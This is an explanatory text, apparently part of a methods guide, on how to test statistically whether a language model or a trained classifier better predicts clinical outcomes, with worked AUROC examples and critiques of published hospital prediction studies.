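Rebalancing is easy to overlook in comparisons with language models. Bigan and Dufour used balanced class weights for logistic regression, the random forest and LightGBM, and Yang, Cao and colleagues used them for logistic regression. The weighting should have little effect on a comparison of AUROCs. But if a study finds that a language model's risks are better calibrated than those of a class-weighted classifier, the weighting may explain the whole difference. The team should refit the classifier without it before drawing any conclusion.

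## Testing whether a difference is real

Suppose the invented hospital evaluates both models on its test set and finds an AUROC of 0.86 for the trees and 0.82 for the language model. The scores would have been slightly different with another 2,000 patients from the same hospital. Before acting on the gap of 0.04, the team needs to know how easily it could have arisen by chance.

### How precise one AUROC is

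Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982), gave a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC, which is the typical size of its chance error:

SE = √( (A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (d × s) )

A is the AUROC, d is the number of patients who died, and s is the number who survived. Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random patients who died both rank above a random survivor. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one random patient who died ranks above two random survivors. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC.

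For an AUROC of 0.86, A² is 0.740, Q₁ is 0.754 and Q₂ is 0.795. The precision then depends on the test set:

| Test set | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 deaths among 200 patients | √((0.12 + 0.24 + 10.13) / 3,111) | 0.058 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| 17 deaths among 2,000 patients | √((0.12 + 0.24 + 110.34) / 33,711) | 0.057 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| 200 deaths among 2,000 patients | √((0.12 + 2.94 + 100.15) / 360,000) | 0.017 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

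The first row uses the size of Zhu and colleagues' MIMIC-IV test set in ClinicRealm. Adding 1,800 survivors, as in the second row, barely makes the estimate more precise, because when deaths are much rarer than survivals, precision depends almost entirely on the number of deaths.

### Why the test has to be paired

The language model's AUROC of 0.82 has a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.86, which overlaps with the trees' interval of 0.83 to 0.89. This overlap does not settle the matter, because both models scored the same patients. If the test set happens to contain many patients whose outcomes are easy to predict, both scores rise. The difference between them therefore varies less than it would if each model had its own test patients:

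SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two AUROCs across repeated test sets. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) introduced a correction of this kind. If r were 0, the standard error of the difference would be 0.025, and the 95% interval would run from −0.01 to 0.09, which includes zero. If r is 0.5, the standard error is 0.018 and the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.075, which excludes zero and indicates that the trees rank patients better.

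In their paper on *pROC*, a software package for such comparisons, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) show how strong this effect can be. They used data from 141 patients with bleeding around the brain to compare the original and smoothed versions of one ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC. A difference of 0.051 had a p-value of 0.0006, while a much smaller difference of 0.015, between two more strongly correlated curves, had a p-value of 0.0000006. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference is zero.

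### The paired bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap imitates new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the patients the team already has. For the invented hospital, it works as follows:

1. Make a file with one row per test patient, containing the outcome, the trees' risk and the language model's risk.
2. Draw 200 rows at random from the patients who died and 1,800 from those who survived, putting each row back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
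3. Calculate both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 2,000 differences.
5. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

The first three samples might look like this:

| Sample | Trees | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.841 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.797 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.033 |

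Each row contains both models' predicted risks, so the two scores rise and fall together. Drawing separate samples for the two models would lose this advantage. The procedure needs no retraining and no new calls to the language model. To get a p-value, Robin and colleagues divide the observed difference by the standard deviation of the bootstrap differences and compare the result with a normal distribution. They use 2,000 samples by default and suggest 10,000 for a fair estimate of an interval's second significant digit.

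The same steps work for the Brier score, net benefit or sensitivity at a fixed threshold. For measures that depend on the death rate, the team should draw all 2,000 rows from the whole test set, so that the number of deaths varies too. If patients have several stays, the team should draw patients and keep each patient's stays together. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a study of eye photographs, did this with 874 patients and their 1,744 images, because treating two eyes of one person as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

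### The DeLong test

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, offered a way to test the difference in AUROC without resampling. For each patient who died, the software calculates the share of survivors whom each model ranks lower. If the trees rank a man who died above 90% of survivors and the language model ranks him above 82%, his difference is 0.08. For each survivor, the software does the same with the share of deaths that each model ranks higher. The average of these differences, in either group, is the difference in AUROC. Its variance is approximately

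V_deaths / 200 + V_survivors / 1,800

where each V is the variance of the differences within that group. If the two models mostly agree about individual patients, both variances are small and the test can detect a small gap. Robin and colleagues found that the DeLong and bootstrap tests agree very well. DeLong is faster, but it applies only to the full AUROC.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that the test applies only to comparing two fixed models on one set of patients that neither model trained on. In their simulations of such comparisons, the test found a difference between equally good models about 5% of the time, as it should. It does not account for how either model would change with different training patients.

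### Three sources of variation

A score can vary with the choice of test patients, the choice of training patients, and chance differences in the language model's answers. Which of these matters depends on the claim.

| Source | How to measure it | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | Paired bootstrap or DeLong test | Always |
| Training patients | Retrain the classifier on different samples and score each version | When the claim is about a kind of classifier, especially with little data |
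| Runs of one prompt | Repeat the calls | Whenever the answers can vary |
| Wordings of the prompt | Score several reasonable wordings | When the claim is about the language model and not one particular prompt |

If the invented hospital is choosing between the trees it has already trained and one finished prompt, it can treat both as fixed. A paper that claims gradient-boosted trees outperform language models must also account for how results vary with the training patients and the prompt, because other researchers will use different ones. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the training sample, the random starting values and the choice of settings all markedly affect results. Varying several of these together came closer to an ideal procedure than varying fewer, and took about a fiftieth of the computation the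 ideal procedure requires.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two of these sources for language models:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction variance comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. On a test of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to reach 11 percentage points to be significant without pairing, and 8 points with pairing. Pairing and averaging each model's results over repeated answers lowered the threshold to 2 to 4 points.

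A hospital can use the same method, but it should calculate the AUROC for each run and then average the AUROCs. Averaging each patient's predicted risks across runs first would create a new and probably better predictor. Staff would have that predictor only if the software also made several calls per patient in real use.

Repeated runs cannot replace a test of variation between patients. If a model always gives the same answer for the same patient, five runs produce five identical AUROCs, even on a test set of 20 patients, which is too small for a precise estimate. Relying on a single run is a smaller problem. If the software makes a separate call for each patient, a paired bootstrap on one run already includes the random variation in the model's answers.

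Testing more patients does not reduce the error from the prompt's wording, because a new wording can shift the answers for every patient at once. Suppose the difference in AUROC has a standard error of 0.018 from the test patients, and reasonable rewordings move it by another 0.015. The combined standard error is √(0.018² + 0.015²) = 0.023. With ten times as many test patients, the error from the patients falls to 0.006, but the combined error falls only to 0.016. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as a test grows, because they shrink while the error from the prompt stays the same.

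*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that prompt framing and irrelevant variables both made language models' hospitalization risk scores less stable. The first five irrelevant variables had the largest effect. A team can write five sensible wordings of the prompt in advance, score them on development patients, and report the range beside the confidence interval.

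### Planning the size of the test set

Riley and colleagues warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing an existing model on new data are too small to give reliable answers. They advise calculating the required sample size for each model and setting. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, but *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 of each can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration.

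Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, distinguish two goals: a sufficiently narrow interval, and a sufficient chance of detecting a difference. For the second, the invented hospital first decides what difference would change its choice of model. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With AUROCs and a correlation like those in the example, this gives roughly the following numbers:

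| True difference in AUROC | Deaths needed | Patients needed at 10% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.03 | 550 | 5,500 |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 12,500 |

Halving the difference the test must detect quadruples the number of patients it needs. The hospital can estimate the correlation by running both models on some development patients, using cross-validation for the trees.

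If calls to the language model are the main cost, the team can save money by scoring all 200 patients who died and a random 600 of the 1,800 survivors. This takes 800 calls instead of 2,000, and the standard error of an AUROC of 0.86 rises only from 0.0169 to 0.0174. For calibration and net benefit, the team would have to count each sampled survivor three times.

### "No significant difference" and the non-inferiority margin

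A small study can easily find no significant difference between two models that differ a great deal. With 17 deaths among 200 patients and the same AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.82, the interval for the difference would be about −0.08 to 0.16, so the language model could be clearly better than the trees or much worse. Reporting this result as "comparable performance" would be a mistake, because the interval is too wide to show that the models perform similarly.

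Suppose the hospital would prefer the language model if it were nearly as good, because it needs no training. It should then run a non-inferiority test. Before opening the test set, the team sets a margin, the largest loss in performance it would accept. The language model is non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for its loss lies below the margin. With a margin of 0.03 in AUROC, four possible results would lead to these conclusions:

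| Deaths in test set | Trees' lead | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | −0.025 to 0.045 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | Language model non-inferior |
| 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.026 | Trees better, but language model non-inferior |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.045 to 0.115 | Language model worse by more than the margin |

The third row is consistent because the trees are better, but by less than the difference that matters to the hospital. Showing equivalence also requires ruling out that the language model is better by more than the margin, so the whole interval must lie between −0.03 and 0.03, as it does in the second and third rows.

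The margin needs a clinical justification, but a change in AUROC is hard to translate into effects on patients. It may be easier to base the margin on how many of the patients who die were flagged, for instance by allowing the language model to flag at most two fewer per 100 deaths than the trees. The margin must also be smaller than the trees' advantage over any free alternative the hospital could use. If a published risk score has an AUROC of 0.83, a margin of 0.03 would let a language model pass without beating that score.

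A badly run study can make non-inferiority easier to show. Poorly tuned trees are easy to match, and errors in the outcome labels tend to push both AUROCs towards 0.5 and so closer together. A team that sets the margin after seeing the results can choose one that the language model passes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that fixed its equivalence bounds in advance. The method also compared two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. A hospital can do the same check by comparing two runs of the same prompt.

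### Brown and colleagues: a large gap with intervals that are too narrow

One of the best-known comparisons of language models with trained classifiers has a statistical flaw, but the difference it found is too large for the flaw to explain. In 2025, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees on two tasks. The first used 28,880 records to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The second used emergency triage information from 393,576 MIMIC-IV records to predict whether a patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours.

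The researchers gave the language models 1,500 randomly chosen records from each dataset, first without examples and then with five similar patients and their outcomes. The tree-based classifier was CatBoost with default settings.

| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
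| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The trees performed much better than GPT-4 on both measures. GPT-4's Brier score of 0.251 for discharge is about what you would get by assigning every patient a 50% risk.

The published confidence intervals are too narrow. GPT-4's interval for predicting discharge is 0.625 to 0.634, or about ±0.005. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an AUROC of 0.63 from 1,500 patients has a standard error of about 0.014 even if half of them went home, which gives an interval of ±0.028.

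The cause is probably how Brown and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 30 bootstrap samples, averaged the scores, and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, a standard test for two groups of independent measurements. But the 30 AUROCs are not independent, because they all come from the same patients. Their standard deviation is already the standard error of the AUROC. Treating them as 30 separate observations divides that standard error by √30, or about 5.5, and turns ±0.028 into ±0.005. Drawing 3,000 samples would shrink the interval to ±0.0005, even with no new patients.

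Such a test can make almost any difference significant. Brown and colleagues also measured how performance changed when they hid demographic details to protect privacy. On the intensive care task, the trees' AUROC was 0.894, 0.894, 0.892 and 0.894 at the four levels of detail, but an analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to several groups, gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

The trees and the language models also seem to have been tested on different patients. Brown and colleagues describe collecting the trees' predictions for every record in the dataset by 10-fold cross-validation. The trees' interval on the intensive care task, 0.894 to 0.895, supports this reading, because even at 5.5 times its width it is much narrower than the language models' 1,500 test patients could produce. Those 1,500 were a random sample, so using different patients should not favour either side, but it rules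 out a paired test. Scoring the trees on the same 1,500 patients would have taken almost no extra work.

The main finding holds despite these criticisms. Suppose only 75 of the 1,500 patients moved to intensive care, the trees had been scored on the same 1,500, and pairing did not reduce the standard error. The difference between the trees and the best GPT-4 result would then have a standard error of about 0.043. The actual gap is 0.284, more than six times as large. On discharge, where the event is probably more common, the gap of 0.209 is also much larger than chance would explain.

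The gap may be different for current models, since both language models tested are several generations old. The inputs for the discharge task also favored the tree models. They included 15 features from audit logs, which track how staff use the electronic health record, and the researchers chose these features because they mattered most to a preliminary CatBoost model. A language model is unlikely to have learned how such activity relates to discharge.

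Studies often make the error of counting repeated calculations as new data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies in leading journals that compared models using cross-validation. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that treats results from different folds as independent, although models from different folds are trained on mostly the same patients. In simulations with two equally good models, the two most common tests of this kind found a significant difference about 19% of the time after one round of 10-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 rounds. The DeLong test had similar problems when applied to pooled cross-validation predictions. Comparing the models on a separate test set avoids these problems.

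### One win among hundreds of comparisons

*REACT-LLM* compares 15 language models with six trained models on seven tasks in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The trained models used default settings and training data from 6,600 patients, and each test set had 600 patients. A language model beat the best trained model once, when Gemini-2-Flash predicted early admission to intensive care on MIMIC-III with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.8540, against 0.8473 for a random forest.

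This win deserves little weight for several reasons. On MIMIC-IV, the same language model lost on the same task, 0.7886 to 0.8416. On MIMIC-III, its AUROC for the task was only 0.646, compared with 0.734 for the best trained model. The standard error of that 0.646 is about 0.023, so a lead of 0.007 on a related measure is well within the range of chance. The task is also odd, because the models received data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient had arrived there within 12 hours of entering the hospital, which was already known by then.

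The number of comparisons matters too. On MIMIC-III alone, testing 15 language models on seven tasks with two measures gives 210 comparisons with the best trained model. If the two models in every comparison were equally good, the language model would still win significantly in about five of them by chance. Chance can therefore explain the single published win, but not the losses, because there are too many of them and most are far too large.

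The simplest protection against false findings is to name one main comparison before opening the test set and treat the rest as exploratory. If several comparisons matter equally, the team can correct for their number. Suppose it tests seven endpoints and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. Without a correction, four are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and only the first two are below it. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those the team reports. It compares the smallest p-value with 1/7 of 0.05, the next with 2/7 and so on, and the first three count as significant.

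REACT-LLM's intervals are hard to compare across the two kinds of model. The trained models' intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples, so they reflect the choice of test patients. The language models' intervals come from five runs at settings meant to give the same answer every time, so they could be close to zero width regardless of the number of patients. The intervals in ClinicalBench, by Chen and colleagues, also come from five runs.

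A significant result can also come from something other than the models' ability. On readmission within 30 days, most of the language models in REACT-LLM had AUROCs below 0.5, and Qwen3-235b scored 0.364 on MIMIC-IV. With 600 patients, that is about four standard errors below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A likely reason is that 27% of the patients died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. A language model that gives the sickest patients the highest risk of readmission would rank many patients in the wrong order, while a trained classifier can learn from the labels that these patients do not return.

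### Thirty test patients

*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) shows how little one can conclude from a very small test set. The task was to predict coronary artery disease from 11 features in a public dataset of 1,190 patients. Maliha and Kabir trained four classifiers on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 20%, or 238 people. They tested GPT and Gemini on only 30 people, half of whom had the disease.

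| Model | Test patients | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 238 | 93% | 89% to 95% |
| Gemini, 15 examples | 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| GPT, no examples | 30 | 67% | 49% to 81% |

The intervals were calculated from the published accuracies. One patient changes a language model's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Chance is a poor explanation for the random forest's lead over GPT without examples. Its lead over Gemini with 15 examples is less certain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03, but one more correct prediction by Gemini would have raised it to about 0.08.

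Every prompt was tested on the same 30 patients, so a paired test can check whether examples helped. Gemini's accuracy rose from 60% with no examples to 80% with 15, a gain of six patients. The published precision and recall show that its correct predictions fell from 14 to 10 among the 15 people with the disease and rose from 4 to 14 among the 15 healthy people. At least ten predictions therefore changed from wrong to right, and at least four from right to wrong. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. That probability would be higher if further predictions changed in both directions. The examples clearly made Gemini less likely to predict disease, but the study cannot show that they made it more accurate.

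The classifiers and the language models also had different inputs. The classifiers received the original values, while the language models received reports generated from those values with another prompt. In the published sample report, chest pain of type 4 appears as "typical angina", although in this dataset type 4 means no chest pain. Giving the language models the original values for the same 238 patients would have removed this problem and allowed a paired comparison with the random forest. This would have required 238 short calls per prompt.

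## What a result says about readiness for clinical use

A comparison on stored records cannot affect anybody's care. A model helps patients only if it also works elsewhere or later, gets its inputs in time and leads staff to act differently, and if those actions do some good. A hospital can check these points in four steps:

| Step | What the hospital does | What can still fail after a win on stored records |
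|---|---|---|
| External validation | Scores the fixed model on patients from another hospital or a later period | Other patients, definitions or testing habits weaken the ranking or shift the right threshold |
| Silent running | Runs the model on live data and hides the results from staff | Inputs arrive late or not at all, or there are too many alerts |
| Study of decisions | Shows the results to staff and records what they do | Staff ignore good advice or follow bad advice |
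| Trial with patient outcomes | Randomly assigns patients, staff or wards to care with or without the model | Staff act on the model, but patients do no better |

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a penalized logistic regression model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

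Part of the gap came from the endpoint. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, and an antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects infection. A comparison on Epic's original labels could not have exposed either problem, because every model would have used the same labels and inputs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, a later study of sepsis models, cites widely varying external AUROCs, from 0.47 to 0.83.

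The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's live scores in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model locally.

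| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But if Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. At Michigan, the 60% sensitivity applies to the remaining 70% of cases (last row), so the model flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases in advance.

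A language model that outperforms a trained classifier at one hospital may not do so at another. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tried to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days. A language model summarized each visit's notes and structured data, then estimated the risk. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash with example visits had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.723 for CatBoost trained on structured data (p = 0.044). At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression.

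Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured data already captured most of the risk, so the notes had less to add. That is plausible, but the two hospitals also used different commercial models. The one language model tested at both, Qwen3-8B, did not beat the best trained classifier at either. The win in New York is also less certain because the winning prompt was the best of four with different numbers of examples. At Vanderbilt, only 106 of the 10,000 patients returned and were admitted, too few to show that the models perform equally well.

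### Silent running on live data

In a silent phase, the hospital can check whether data arrive on time, whether the risks are calibrated and how many alerts staff would get. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends a silent phase as the first stage of deployment, followed by a workflow pilot and then a study of the model's impact. At GOSH, a children's hospital in London, researchers ran a length-of-stay model silently on 1,052 admissions over six months, storing predictions where clinicians could not see them.

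Hiding the predictions also protects the outcome labels. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside and the patient survives as a result, the alert counts as a false alarm. With sepsis, an alert can also make itself look correct, because the usual definition relies partly on orders for antibiotics and cultures. An alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since staff were already receiving the new model's alerts during their study. They found it reassuring that the recorded sepsis rates did not change.

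The invented hospital could run its trees and its language model on the same new admissions without showing clinicians the predictions. This would give a second paired comparison, on patients admitted after the language model's weights were fixed, and would show how many calls fail or return too late.

### When a model reads its own earlier estimate

Many hospital models score the same patient repeatedly. The trees calculate each risk from the latest row alone, but a language model may also receive its previous answer, for instance if the software keeps one conversation open per patient. A test with a single prediction time cannot measure how that previous answer affects the next one.

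Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how seeing a previous assessment affects a model's risk estimates for 2,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. Half later needed mechanical ventilation, and the other half were similar in age, sex and type of unit. Qwen3-8B estimated each patient's risk of ventilation within the next day at up to four points in the first 24 hours. It made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added. Adding the assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error also rose in the other seven models tested.

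The researchers then kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous risk in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The increase was 24 points in a second group of patients, where the task was to predict the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

An earlier estimate can reasonably have some influence on the model's prediction, because it could reflect information that the current data lack, and the model could not have detected that the researchers had made this one up. The stronger evidence against using an earlier estimate is that the model's own real estimates also made its predictions worse overall.

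Qwen3-8B also raised its estimates by 45 points on average after strong signs of worsening breathing, but lowered them by only 26 after equally strong signs of improvement. For moderate and strong evidence, the imbalance remained when Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the room the estimate had to rise or fall, so differences in room do not fully explain it. Telling the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated slightly increased its average error.

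These were small open models, and Qwen3-8B ranked patients only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.54. Matching on age, sex and unit made the task harder, but the model's Brier score of 0.28 was still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The study therefore does not show how a stronger model would behave. A hospital can still use the study's simple test on its own model, and it has a reason to leave earlier predictions out of the prompt unless they improve the result.

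### What staff do with the output

An accurate alert adds nothing if staff are already treating the patient. In the 2021 Michigan study, Epic's model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis.

A model can also do well on its own without helping the people who use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians who worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The language model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

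Wrong advice can harm clinical decisions more than correct advice improves them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. After adjustment, this group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 points lower than the other group's, even though all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output.

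The problem also occurs with real patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics. The reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 other encounters, the tool led the clinician to remove a risk that had been in the original notes.

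These studies concern diagnosis and treatment advice, whereas a predicted risk of 30% is not a recommendation. Its effect depends on the action the hospital takes in response, so the hospital should test the prediction and the response together.

### Trials with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in the same group of Kenyan clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The AI system read the officer's entries during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with comments.

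Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with advice and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the advice, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The trial found no significant benefit, but it was designed to detect a halving of failures and could easily have missed a smaller reduction. Experts gave higher ratings to notes from officers who had the advice, and judged their diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate.

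The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 20% of these encounters and partly in 57%. Better advice from a stronger model would not by itself have solved this problem.

The trial tested help during consultations, not a predicted risk, so it cannot show whether a prompted model's risk predictions help patients. It does show how a model's benefit can shrink before it reaches patients. In the invented test set of 2,000, a good model flags 160 of the 200 patients who die. If staff respond to half of these alerts, and responding saves one in ten of the patients, the model prevents eight deaths and lowers mortality from 10% to 9.6%. A second model that flags only 140 would prevent seven. A trial would need about 87,000 patients in each arm to detect the drop to 9.6%, and far more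 to detect the difference between the two models. A hospital that cannot run such a trial can still measure how often and how quickly staff respond to alerts.

### Differences after deployment

**Updates and drift.** The invented hospital's trees stay the same until somebody retrains them, but a company can update a language model at any time. An update may change the predicted risks, and the threshold and any recalibration were fitted to the old version. Vendors also update trained models, as Epic did. In either case, the hospital can keep a fixed set of several hundred past records and run the model on them after every update. Because the records are the same each time, a jump in the share of flagged patients from 15% to 25% means the model has changed.

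This check does not detect local drift, in which the patients, treatments or laboratory methods change. The trees may then rely on patterns that no longer hold. A zero-shot language model was not trained on the local patterns, so it relies on them less, but a change in the death rate can still spoil its calibration. Both models need regular checks against recent outcomes.

Agweyu and colleagues put the language model's cost at $0.04 per patient. At that price, one prediction for each of 10,000 admissions costs $400. Epic's model recalculates every 15 minutes, and running the language model that often for 500 beds would take 48,000 calls a day and cost about $700,000 a year. Prices vary by model and prompt length, but the total also depends on the number of predictions per patient.

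In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best prompt in New York used about 17,600 tokens per visit. They also report about 56,300 tokens per visit, but that is the total for four versions of the prompt, and a hospital would run only one. The best prompt took 1.4 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for the trained classifiers, but the delay would not matter for a prediction made once a day.

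**Privacy.** Tree-based models can run on an ordinary hospital server. To use a language model, a hospital needs much stronger hardware or must send records to an outside company. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, show that running a language model on-site is practical for a large hospital. They ran Qwen3-235B at a university hospital in Brussels as an assistant for 28 physicians. A hospital that chooses an open model for privacy should test that model, because a stronger closed model's score is weak evidence of how the open model will perform.

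**Explanations.** A logistic regression's calculation explains its prediction. A language model explains its prediction by generating more text, which can be false, or can sound convincing without reflecting how the model arrived at the number. Liu and colleagues found at least one unsupported clinical fact in about 24% of Gemini's patient summaries, using an automatic check that they describe as a rough screen.

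A team can test the model's explanations on development patients. If an explanation gives a lactate of 4.1 as the reason for a high predicted risk, the team can change the lactate to 1.0 and run the prompt again. If the predicted risk hardly changes, the explanation was probably wrong.

### Comparing subgroups

The model with the better overall score may still be worse for some groups of patients. The team should choose the subgroups before opening the test set, score both models on the same patients in each, and report the number of deaths beside every result. The main difficulty is that small subgroups give imprecise results. In a subgroup of 400 patients with 40 deaths, for example, an AUROC of 0.86 has a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.93.

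The team should compare calibration, sensitivity and false alarms by subgroup, as well as AUROC. AUROC within a subgroup does not show whether the group's predicted risks are all too low, which would give that group fewer alerts. In their audit of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues compared scores and AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Differences in performance mostly followed the groups' sepsis rates, and they found no sign that the model was disproportionately worse for any group.

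Some fairness measures compare error rates across groups. Equal rates mean little when a model ranks patients barely better than chance, because a program that flags patients at random also has roughly equal error rates across groups. The next table compares such a program with the trees on the invented test set, where each flags about 26% of all patients.

| | Group A: 160 deaths | Group B: 40 deaths | Gap in sensitivity |
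|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 42 flagged (26%) | 10 flagged (26%) | None |
| Trees | 131 flagged (82%) | 29 flagged (73%) | 9 points |

The random program has no gap between the groups, but it misses three-quarters of the deaths in each. The trees find far more of the deaths in both groups, with a gap that the hospital should investigate, although with only 40 deaths in group B it could be due to chance. Because a model can be equal across groups and still predict poorly, the fairness results that Brown and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are hard to interpret, as neither model's AUROC exceeded 0.64.

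A single error rate can mislead. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a language model with intensive care specialists. The model rated fewer of the patients who later developed the complication as "low" risk than the specialists did, but because it used "low" less often for everyone, not because it ranked patients better.

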